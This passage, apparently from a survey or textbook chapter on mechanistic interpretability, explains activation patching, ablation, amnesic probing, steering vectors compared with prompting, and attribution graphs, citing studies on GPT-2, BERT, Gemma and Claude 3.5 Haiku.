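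An observation that is 1.65 times as dense in the new environment therefore has z₁ = 1, however complicated f is. One can estimate the density ratio by training a classifier to tell the two environments apart, because with equal amounts of data from each, the log-odds of an ideal classifier equal the logarithm of this ratio. If the average of z₂ had also risen by 1, the logarithm would have been z₁ + z₂ − 1, and the classifier would have recovered only the sum of the two factors. So the new environment helps most when the investigator knows that it changed a single factor.

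The argument extends partly to factors that cause one another. If z₁ influences z₂, their joint density is p(z₁) p(z₂ | z₁). An intervention that changes only the distribution of z₁ leaves the second term unchanged, so that term cancels and the ratio still depends only on z₁. But an intervention that sets z₂ by a new rule replaces the second term, so the ratio becomes p_new(z₂) / p(z₂ | z₁), which depends on both factors. The investigator then needs further comparisons to separate an effect from its cause.

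Clean interventions on hidden factors are rare outside simulations, so researchers have looked for weaker substitutes. *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues) shows that data conditioned on concepts can replace strict interventions. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng and colleagues, 2025) proves that sufficiently diverse classes of data can identify hidden concepts without assumptions about the form of the mixing function. When the classes are not diverse enough to identify everything, comparing some of them can still identify part of it.

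Another approach restricts the mixing function. *Interaction Asymmetry* (2025) assumes that parts of the same concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts do. In the simplest version, each pixel of an image depends on only one object. A looser version lets several objects affect a pixel as long as their contributions are simply added together, and the proofs also cover the next level of complexity. Under these conditions the concepts can be separated, but the guarantee depends on an assumption about how the data is produced, and the data alone may not be enough to confirm that assumption.

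These theorems concern the factors behind the data, and a network may not represent all of them. The theorems apply to a layer's activations only where the activations preserve the factors, because the layer can then be treated as another unknown mixture of them. An investigator can then create new environments by choosing different inputs, which is much easier than changing the world. But inputs chosen to vary one factor often vary others too, so correlated concepts can cause errors in this classifier, as they do in a probe.

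## Testing whether a variable causes an outcome

An internal variable may closely match one we understand and still have no effect on the output, so the next step is to intervene on it. This is easier in a network than in most systems because an investigator can run the same input twice, changing one internal variable the second time and leaving everything before it the same, whereas a doctor cannot both treat and not treat the same patient.

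### The procedure

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the usual way to run such a test. With a random comparison added, it has five steps:

1. Choose two inputs that differ in the known variable and lead to different outputs, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Choose an outcome measure. A language model gives every possible next token a score, its *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities. A common measure is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris", which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.
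3. Run the model on both inputs and record the activations and outcomes.
4. Run one of the inputs again with the opaque variable set to its value from the other run, and record the new outcome.
5. Repeat step 4 with random variables of the same size, and repeat the whole test on many pairs.

The choice of input pair determines which variables the test can find. Pairing the Colosseum sentence with its Italian translation would locate variables for language, not for landmarks. The test also can't find anything that both inputs have in common. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two prompts, one asking which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asking which country Joe Biden leads. Patching between these prompts finds the parts of the model that distinguish the two leaders, but not the parts that make the answer a country.

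To compare results across pairs, it helps to put the outcome on a common scale. Call one input clean and the other altered, and suppose the investigator copies a value from the clean run into the altered one. Then

score = (patched − altered) / (clean − altered).

If the outcome is 4 on the clean run, −2 on the altered run and 1 after patching, the score is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so the patch recovers half the difference. A score of 0 means no effect and 1 means full recovery, though scores can fall outside this range. The patch also changes which answer the model ranks higher, because the outcome goes from negative to positive. If the altered run had given −8 and the patched run −2, the score would also be 0.5, but the model would still rank the wrong answer higher. The number of answers that change is therefore worth reporting alongside the average score.

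Comparing a variable with random ones shows how much of its effect comes from disturbing the network at all. A direction that is no different from random has a 1 in 100 chance of having a larger effect than all 99 random directions it is compared with. But the random variables have to change the activations by about as much as the tested variable does. Most SAE features are inactive on any given input, so removing a random one is a weak control because it usually changes nothing.

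### Choosing the replacement value

*Ablation* means removing a variable's contribution. Zero ablation sets the variable to 0, mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, and resampling ablation replaces it with its value from a run on another input.

Zero has no special meaning for most internal variables. Suppose a unit holds 100 on every input and the next layer adds it to the output. Setting the unit to zero (zero ablation) lowers the output by 100, even though the unit carries no information about the input. Replacing the unit with its average (mean ablation) correctly leaves the output unchanged. Mean ablation works less well for a variable that is always either −1 or 1, because the average may be a value that the network never produces. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, recommends zero ablation only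 when no contrasting pair of inputs is available.

Resampling replaces an activation with a value it takes on another input, but that value may never occur in combination with the other activations. In the toy network for addition, h1 and h2 are equal on every input, so copying only h1 from a run where it has a different value produces a state that no input can produce.

All these tests fit one formula, which Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, take from causal mediation analysis. A *mediator* is a variable z on the path from an input x to an outcome m. The *indirect effect* of changing z from its normal value z₁ to another value z₂ is

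m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂)),

where "do" marks a value that somebody has set. The methods differ only in where z₂ comes from, but they can give different answers about the same variable.

### Necessary and sufficient variables

Patching can go in two directions. *Denoising* copies a clean value into the altered run to test whether the variable is sufficient to restore the clean behaviour. *Noising* copies an altered value into the clean run to test whether the variable is necessary to maintain that behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda use two small circuits to show why the two tests can give different results. In both circuits, A and B are on in the clean run and off in the altered run.

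| | Does clean A restore the altered run? | Does altered A break the clean run? |
|---|---|---|
| Output needs both A and B | No | Yes |
| Output needs either A or B | Yes | No |

An investigator using only denoising would miss A in the first circuit, and one using only noising would miss it in the second.

Sufficiency is also easy to misread. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An *attention head*, a part of a layer that moves information between tokens, copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's clean value is sufficient to restore the answer, but only because that value comes from a run in which the attention head had copied "Nobel".

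The same tests apply to sets of variables. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) replaces activations with an SAE's reconstruction of them to test whether the SAE's features are sufficient for a task. To test whether the features are necessary, it replaces the activations with the part the SAE failed to reconstruct plus the average reconstruction.

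### Direct and indirect effects

A variable can affect the output directly, through other variables, or both. Suppose B = 2A and the output is A + B. Raising A from 1 to 2 raises the output from 3 to 6. To measure the direct effect, the investigator raises A to 2 in the sum but holds B at 2, so the output is 4, an increase of 1. To measure the effect through B, they keep A at 1 in the sum but compute B as if A were 2, so the output is 1 + 4 = 5, an increase of 2. Here the two effects add up to the total increase of 3.

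This technique is called *path patching*. Ordinary patching changes A for everything that comes after it, so it would give a total of 3 whether or not B was involved. The effects of the separate paths don't always add up to the total effect. If the output were A × B with B = A, raising A from 1 to 3 would raise the output by 8, but changing A along either path alone would raise it by only 2. The remaining 4 comes from both inputs to the multiplication changing at once, so it belongs to neither path.

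### How backup components hide a cause

Ablating a variable may have little effect because another part of the network makes up for the loss. For example, GPT-2 completes "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues (2023) found attention heads that copy the right name to the end of such sentences. When they ablated these "name movers", other heads that normally contributed little began copying the name.

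Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study of this behaviour, known as the Hydra effect, in which the backup made up for about 70% of what was lost. If a component normally adds 10 to the right answer's logit, ablating it would then lower the logit by only about 3. Ablation would still show that the component has an effect, but would understate its size.

If a component has a perfect backup, ablating that component alone will not change the output. Mueller and colleagues quote the philosopher David Lewis's definition, under which an event depends on a cause only if the event would not have happened without that cause. In this sense, the output depends on neither the component nor its backup, even though one of them produced it. A small effect from ablation is therefore weak evidence that a variable plays no part. An investigator can ablate the suspected backup at the same time, or hold all later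 components at their original values so that they cannot respond. Denoising can also help, because either component may be enough to restore the answer.

### Information that the network does not use

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed the information that a probe finds to see whether the network uses it. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property on the activations of BERT, then removed the probe's direction. For a direction w of length one, this means replacing the activations h with

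h′ = h − (w·h)w,

after which w·h′ = 0. They repeated this with new probes until none did better than always guessing the most common label. They then checked how well BERT could still predict words, and compared this with removing the same number of random directions. Before any removal, its accuracy was about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
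|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad parts of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Phrase starts | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Phrase ends | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could detect where phrases start and end, but removing this information did not hurt the model's performance. Elazar and colleagues conclude that high probe accuracy does not mean later parts of the network use the information.

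That conclusion is limited because BERT could see the words it was predicting, and repeating a visible word hardly requires phrase boundaries. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries slightly when predicting hidden words.

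The large effects at the top of the table are less trustworthy. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the test for the first three properties, but not for phrase boundaries. With the original method, random removal did *more* damage than targeted removal for two of the three. The paper also tested two newer methods, which remove at most 45 directions. With these, removing grammatical relations lowered word accuracy to 79% or 87%, depending on the method, while random removal left it at about 94%. The network does seem to use this information, but far less than the original drop to 7% suggested.

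An intervention can fail by removing too little or too much. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure both failures with separately trained probes. *Completeness*, C, is how fully the intervention changes the target property, and *selectivity*, S, is how well it leaves other properties alone. They combine the two as

reliability = 2CS / (C + S).

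An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity but no completeness, so its reliability is 0. Canby and colleagues tested six methods on subject-verb agreement in BERT. No method was reliable in every layer. Removing a property was much less reliable than changing it to another value, for example from singular to plural, so changing a variable is usually better than erasing it. These scores rely on probes, so they would miss any information that the probes could not detect.

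Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied a similar test to a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. They ranked SAE features by how closely they aligned with the probe's direction, and separately by how sensitive the answer was to small changes in them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Removing 16 of these shared features changed 13% of answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing equally large sets of features that ranked highly only for alignment with the probe changed about 6%, and removing random sets changed 1%.

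We would expect the shared features to have more effect, because the researchers chose them partly for their estimated effect on the answer. The difference was also smaller on statements held out from the ranking, at 12.2% against 8.5%. The more useful finding is that the features closest to the probe's direction had so little effect. One likely reason is that the ranking ignored how active each feature was, and a feature that never fires cannot affect an answer. When Tiwari and colleagues took activity into account, 16 features changed 17.6% of answers. But changing a model's answers does not necessarily make it more honest. In one test, removing shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", regardless of whether the statements were true.

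Networks may carry unused information because they have already used it in earlier layers. In the image-counting networks studied in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, a special token that collects information for the final answer already held the count by the middle layers. In the last layers, attention no longer seemed to pass on what the other tokens held.

### Can a patch create the cause it finds?

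So far, the danger has been missing a cause or exaggerating one. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that patching can also make an unused direction look like a cause. To patch one direction v of length one, an investigator changes the activations h to

h + (p′ − p)v,

where p is the position of h along v and p′ is the position of the other run's activations. Everything perpendicular to v stays the same.

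Their example is a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units, u1 = x, u2 = 0 and u3 = x, and the output is 2·u2 + u3. u1 varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. u2 could affect the output but is *dormant*, because it is 0 on every input. Only u3 carries the input to the output. The table shows what happens when a run on input 1 is patched with values from a run on input 5.

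| Patched variable | u1 | u2 | u3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| u1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| u2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| u3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Direction (u1 + u2)/√2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

In the last row, the two runs differ by 4/√2 along the direction, so the patch adds 2 to both u1 and u2. The difference between the runs comes entirely from u1, but the output changes only because the patch changed u2. It changes exactly as it would if the patch had replaced the real variable.

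Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2's completion of sentences about two people, where one variable that matters is which name comes first. They used training to find directions whose patches would make the model give the wrong name, both in the residual stream and in a layer's *MLP*, the part that processes each token separately. The MLP expands 768 numbers into 3,072 units and then compresses them back to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations cannot affect its output. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of 100% means that the average preference disappeared.

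| Patched variable | Preference reduced by | Wrong name given |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the entire MLP doesn't help. The residual stream direction passes both checks. The search also found an effective direction after the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding one in the MLP cannot be evidence of something the network learned.

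*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argues that "illusion" is the wrong word, because the test also rejects good explanations. In the small network, the direction of u3 is (0, 0, 1). Removing the part that cannot affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector gives 1.8 instead of 5. So u3, the variable that actually causes the output, seems to be an illusion too.

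The calculation depends on using a vector with length less than one. If we rescale (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length one, as the definition of patching requires, the hidden units become 1, 1.6 and 1.8, and the output is 5. But rescaling restores the full effect of the suspicious direction too, because its connected part points the same way as u3's. With the shorter vectors, the suspicious direction gives 2.6 and looks better than u3. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test fails to separate good directions from bad ones in this network, though not because it singles out u3. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial here, since rotating the hidden units would exchange the directions' roles. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP with other components.

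Wu and colleagues also dispute the experiments. They consider changing 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything, because GPT-2 gets over 90% of these sentences right. They also point out that a 50% reduction in preference could mean that the right answer's probability fell from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same task, and that three with this much effect would together change the answer. In a further experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction may not work for any other pair.

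The two teams disagree partly about what a patch shows. Changing the suspicious direction changes the output, but this does not establish that the network normally sends information that way. The teams agree on where GPT-2 holds the order of the names, since Wu and colleagues also found a residual stream direction that changed about 70% of answers. The safest course for an investigator is to search where all the relevant information has to pass, test on new examples, and check whether patching the whole component has a similar effect. Investigators can also run the search on a component with random weights. If it succeeds there, a success on the trained component needs stronger evidence.

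### A machine whose workings are known

These methods are hard to judge on networks because nobody knows the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) instead applied neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers. Engineers understand this processor completely, and a simulation gave the researchers access to all 3,510 transistors.

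"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports disabling each transistor in a processor in turn and checking whether the processor could still start three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling some of the remaining 385 stopped only one game. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that a particular game happens to need, so it would be misleading to call any of them "Donkey Kong transistors".

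The game did not start without the transistor, so the causal finding was correct, but it does not establish what the transistor does. Starting a game involves a huge number of operations, so a failure to start gives little indication of which one went wrong. Jonas and Kording suggest that the test would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation. Activation patching narrows the test in a similar way, by using pairs of inputs that differ in one variable.

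Methods based only on observation also misled Jonas and Kording. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none of those they examined had a direct role in setting it. They also used *Granger causality*, which tests whether one signal's past helps predict another's future. It correctly showed that the registers, which store numbers, influence the accumulator, which holds results, but in *Pitfall* it missed the influence in the other direction. They did not try activation patching, so their results count more against relying on single lesions and correlations than against current methods.

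### Does a causal claim need a well-defined variable first?

The "Donkey Kong transistor" is a badly chosen variable, and more lesioning would not improve it. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán raised a similar problem about medicine in 2016. The question of whether obesity causes death has no single answer until we specify an intervention on obesity, because changing somebody's weight through exercise, surgery or illness could affect their survival differently.

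Setting a unit in a neural network to 3 is a completely specified intervention, but describing that intervention as making the model more truthful is ambiguous. "Truthful" could mean stating facts correctly, reporting the model's own beliefs or following an instruction to be honest, and an intervention could change one of these without changing the others.

A stronger version of the argument holds that no formal method can check this choice of variables. Causal graphs and formulas for effects start from a list of variables, so we cannot use them to check whether the list is right. Unsupervised methods replace this choice with others, since someone still picks the data, the layer and the penalty that makes an SAE sparse. On this view, every claim about a model's "truthfulness" depends on a person looking at examples and judging that the label fits.

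In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ask investigators to state which quantity they want to know, which interventions they allow, and which explanations they cannot distinguish with their evidence. For example, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no analysis of that data can separate them. Mathematics can therefore show that the evidence is insufficient to identify the chosen variables. A person must still decide which of the recovered variables should be called "sentiment".

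The chosen list may also leave out something important. In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) let a user choose understandable features of an image, such as a bird's curved beak, and then look for those that cause a classifier's prediction. A feature might accompany the prediction only because both depend on something the user omitted. Their method can detect some of these cases from patterns of statistical independence, given assumptions about how causes produce those patterns. It can therefore sometimes work with an incomplete list, but it takes the meaning of each feature as given.

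We can also test whether a variable is defined well enough for a particular purpose. Suppose an investigator tries three ways of making answers more "helpful": adding detail, correcting errors and improving the tone. If each has a different effect on the score a model gives the answers, then "helpfulness" is too vague to have a single effect. We can detect this difference without human judgement. If the effects are the same, the variable is usable for those three changes, but "helpfulness" could still be the wrong name for it.

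People do have to choose and name variables, but that doesn't make every choice equally good. The choice also matters more for some variables than for others. People may well disagree about whether an answer is deceptive, but hardly about the sum of two digits. For variables like deception, investigators should publish their definition and labelled examples along with their code, so that others can check them. In Kumar's study of deception probes, checking the labels revealed that many were wrong, which a more precise intervention on the model would not have revealed.

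## Predicting what changing a variable will do

An intervention can show that a variable affects the output without showing what a different intervention would do. To test whether we can predict this, we write down how much we expect the outcome to change, intervene on the variable, and compare the result with our forecast. We can do this without knowing what the variable means. Repeating the test over many variables and inputs gives a score, such as the correlation between predicted and measured effects.

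The simplest forecast uses a derivative. If m is the outcome and an investigator adds α times a direction v to the activations h, then

m(h + αv) − m(h) ≈ α(∇m · v).

In the toy network for addition, this estimate is exact for h1, because adding α to h1 always raises the output by α. Most networks contain thresholds, which limit how far the estimate holds. Suppose the output is max(0, h − 1) and h is 0.5. The derivative is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero. This is right for increases of up to 0.5, but an increase of 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.5. An estimate should therefore come with the range of changes it covers.

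Variables also differ in how strongly we must change them to produce an effect. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) predicts the required strength for SAE features from their geometry. In a 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of features in layer 20 did not respond at any strength tested, compared with 46% in layer 36. The study included these features in its rank correlations, but its regressions cover only features that responded.

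### Steering

*Steering* adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model writes:

h ← h + αv.

The vector v can be the average activation on texts with a concept minus the average on texts without it (*difference in means*), the weights of a linear probe, or an SAE feature's decoder direction. One can also train v to make the desired text more probable. If v has length one, α is the distance the activation moves.

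A direction estimated from few examples can be unreliable. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that directions from 5 to 30 examples varied enough to hide the differences between ways of writing the prompts. Steering also worked badly when the model did not represent the behaviour well as a single direction. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering works better when the two groups of activations separate clearly along the line between their averages, which can be checked in advance.

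The effect of steering depends on the strength α as well as the direction. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports steering a model towards seven kinds of question. For every kind, the score for matching the target rose with α, but the score for fluency and format fell as α became large. The best target-matching score exceeded 0.9 for four kinds and was about 0.6 to 0.7 for the others. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives an example of the same pattern with an SAE feature for hair. At low strength, the model continued "She saw" with a woman dressed in black. At a higher strength, it wrote about a girl whose hair was a mess, and at an even higher strength, it repeated the word "hair".

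Studies report different effects of increasing steering strength because they measure different things. In the theory of *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve and levels off. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that the expression of most personality traits peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Both results can hold. A model that only repeats "hair" gives hair words a very high probability, but a judge may not consider its text a good expression of anything.

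A probe's reading is a poor measure of how well steering along the probe's own direction works. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), a strength of 3 made the model explain more and a strength of 5 made it repeat words, but the probe's reading kept rising. The investigator should therefore score the text itself, and should choose α on different prompts from those used for the final score. For example, *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) divided 16 sentence openings into five groups, chose among 14 strengths using four of the groups, and tested the choice on the fifth.

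### Steering compared with prompting

Asking a model to write about a concept such as hair is much easier than steering it, so prompting is an important baseline. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *AxBench* on 500 concepts, using two sizes of the Gemma 2 model and two layers in each. For each concept, they tried 14 steering strengths on ten instructions, chose the strength that did best on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half. A language model rated each response 0, 1 or 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

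They also tested how well each method could detect the concepts. In the table, LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, and ReFT-r1 is a direction they trained to both detect and steer.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
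| SAE feature, chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The lowest overall score above zero is 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at most about one response in six scored at least one point on all three scales. The table also shows that how well a method detects concepts is a poor guide to how well it steers. Linear probes detected concepts almost as well as any method but were among the worst for steering. Choosing SAE features with labelled data greatly improved detection without improving steering.

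Arad and colleagues argue that SAE features did badly because researchers had chosen them by what activates them. They distinguish *input features*, which respond to a pattern in the text, from *output features*, which make particular words more likely. Few features are strongly both, and output features mostly occur in later layers. To recognise one, Arad and colleagues first list the 20 tokens that the feature's direction should promote most. They then amplify the feature once on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and compute

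(1 − r/|V|) p,

where p is the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, r is its rank, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The *output score* is the increase in this quantity. The hair feature had an output score of 0.81. A feature that detected the word "primary" had a score of 0.000005, and steering with it never gave a useful result.

Using a feature's output score to predict whether steering with it will work takes little compute. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 gave steering scores of 0.546 and 0.470 in the two layers of the larger model, where AxBench had reported 0.191 and 0.140. But Arad and colleagues scored 0.293 and 0.387 without the filter, so most of the gain over AxBench in the later layer did not come from filtering. The filter also makes the test easier by removing the concepts whose features are hardest to steer with.

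Better labels also help. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched SAE features to the tags people gave posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept the 50 best matches for each site and chose α separately for each. Steering then came close to LoRA's score in AxBench on several sites, but it still did worse than prompting. They also filtered features by output score, but removing this filter made only a modest difference. By contrast, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found across several tasks that the features with the strongest statistical association were not the best for steering. Association may have been enough for Jørgensen and Hansen because they strictly selected common topics.

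Trained steering has since outperformed prompting on this benchmark. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found that a prompt changes a model's activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same amount at every token. To reproduce the prompt's effect, they trained a direction for each layer and a small function that sets the strength at each token. This scored 1.120 on the larger Gemma model, compared with 1.075 for prompting, and 0.871 against 0.731 on the smaller one, though there the answers became noticeably less relevant. HyperSteer, an earlier method that trains a network to produce the intervention, also scored slightly above prompting on both models. The best method that used one direction in one layer reached only 0.903 on the larger model, so the intervention that best controls a concept is more complicated than a single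 variable.

### Tracing effects from one variable to another

Steering forecasts the effect of a variable on the output. To forecast its effects on other internal variables, we need to know how they are connected. Path patching, which separates the direct effect of a variable from its effects through others, can establish this one connection at a time. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the study that found GPT-2's name movers, used the following procedure for a sender and a receiver:

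1. Run the model on the original input, giving the sender its value from another input and holding all other attention heads at their original values.
2. Record the value that the receiver would have computed.
3. Run the original input again with the receiver set to that value, and measure the change in the outcome.

An investigator using path patching starts from the output and finds the heads that affect it directly, then the heads that affect those, and so on. *The Same But Different* (2024) notes that path patching on its own identifies which heads are important, but that finding out what they do takes further work.

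With many variables this becomes slow. A thousand features in sequence have 499,500 possible connections, and each needs its own runs. Derivatives are much faster to use, because one backward pass estimates the effects of all earlier variables on one later variable. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) looked for small networks of SAE features that cause a behaviour. They found thousands of these circuits for behaviours that a program had picked out. Tracing the circuits took no human labels, but using them to make a classifier work better on new kinds of data did. People looked at the features in the classifier's circuit and removed those they judged irrelevant to the task.

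### How to build an attribution graph

An *attribution graph* maps how features affected one another and the output on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds one in five steps.

1. **Train a replacement.** A *transcoder* is like a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. In the *cross-layer* version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The replacement model uses these features in place of the MLPs.
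2. **Correct it for one prompt.** At each layer and token, the researchers add an *error term*, the difference between the real MLP output and the predicted one. They also hold the attention patterns and the scaling factors of the normalisation steps at their original values. The corrected model now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. This is true by construction, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.
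3. **Compute the edges.** With these values fixed, each feature's input is a weighted sum of earlier activations. The edge from a source s to a target t is a_s · w_st, where a_s is the activation of the source and w_st is its weight in the target's input. All the edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold.
4. **Prune.** Removing the least influential nodes typically leaves a tenth of them, at the cost of about 20% of the explained behaviour.
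5. **Group and test.** People combine features with similar roles, label the groups, and then check the graph by intervening on the original model.

The first three steps give a complete set of forecasts before anyone has named a feature.

### Reading edges between features nobody has named

Let p, q and r be features with no labels. On some prompt, p has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 into r, so its edge is 3. The edge from q to r is −1, and an error term contributes 0.5. The input to r is then 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5.

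We can see from this that p supports r on this prompt and q suppresses it. We can also predict that halving p would lower r's input to 1, and that removing q would raise it to 3.5. The sizes of the edges add up to 4.5. The error term supplies 11% of that total, and we don't know where that part of r's input comes from.

Influence along longer paths follows by multiplication. Ameisen and colleagues replace each edge by its size and divide by the total going into the same node. Here p supplies 3/4.5 = 0.67 of r's input. If r supplies 0.6 of the output's input and p supplies another 0.1 directly, p's total influence on the output is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.5. For a whole graph with a matrix A of these shares, the influence along all paths is

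B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

This ranks the features by importance, but because it ignores signs it does not tell us whether p raises or lowers the output.

Edges can also show which features form a unit. In a prompt that asked for an acronym of "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "Digital", and all three had positive edges to the same later features. An investigator could treat them as one variable on this prompt without knowing that they concern a word starting with D. Interventions can show whether groups of features act in parallel or in sequence. When a model was completing a sentence about Michael Jordan's sport, suppressing either the "sport" features or the "Michael Jordan" features made the model much less likely to answer "basketball" but had little effect on the other group. This suggests that the two groups affect the answer through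 parallel paths, and an investigator could infer this without knowing what either group represents.

*DifFRACT* (2026) tried to correct an image model's bias towards particular colours by changing some of its features. It compared choosing features by their edges with a simpler method, choosing features that tend to be active together. On one model, choosing by edges corrected the bias more often and destroyed the pictured object less often, though it still destroyed a third of the objects. So edges seem to contain useful information about effects beyond what co-occurrence provides.

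Connections that hold for all prompts are harder to interpret. Millions of features share the same residual stream, so two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them, which has no effect in practice. Ameisen and colleagues multiply each weight by the source feature's average activation, counting that activation as zero whenever the target feature is inactive. This removes many meaningless connections, but it makes the result depend heavily on which features happen to be active together.

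### How much the graphs explain

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They report that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Other measures of coverage are higher because they are less strict. Without error terms, the largest replacement for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original 50% of the time, on prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. With error terms, the *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt without ending at an error term. The *completeness score* gives partial credit, based on how much of each important node's input comes from known sources. One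 example graph had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. More recently, *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reported scores of 0.617 and 0.902 over 100 prompts with an improved transcoder.

The method takes the attention patterns as given, so no score covers them. A graph can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why. In the acronym example, the word "National" had little influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acted mainly through the attention patterns.

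### Testing the graph's forecasts

Lindsey and colleagues tested a graph for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The graph contained a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features to "Austin", and another from "capital" to features that promote naming a capital. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the features that promote naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals instead. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland changed the answer to "Sacramento".

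A forecast can also succeed for the wrong reason. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph had one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size. It correctly predicted which part of the answer would change when features were suppressed, but a plausible explanation of the exact digit failed. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a last digit of 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it now added 9 to itself and got a last digit of 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

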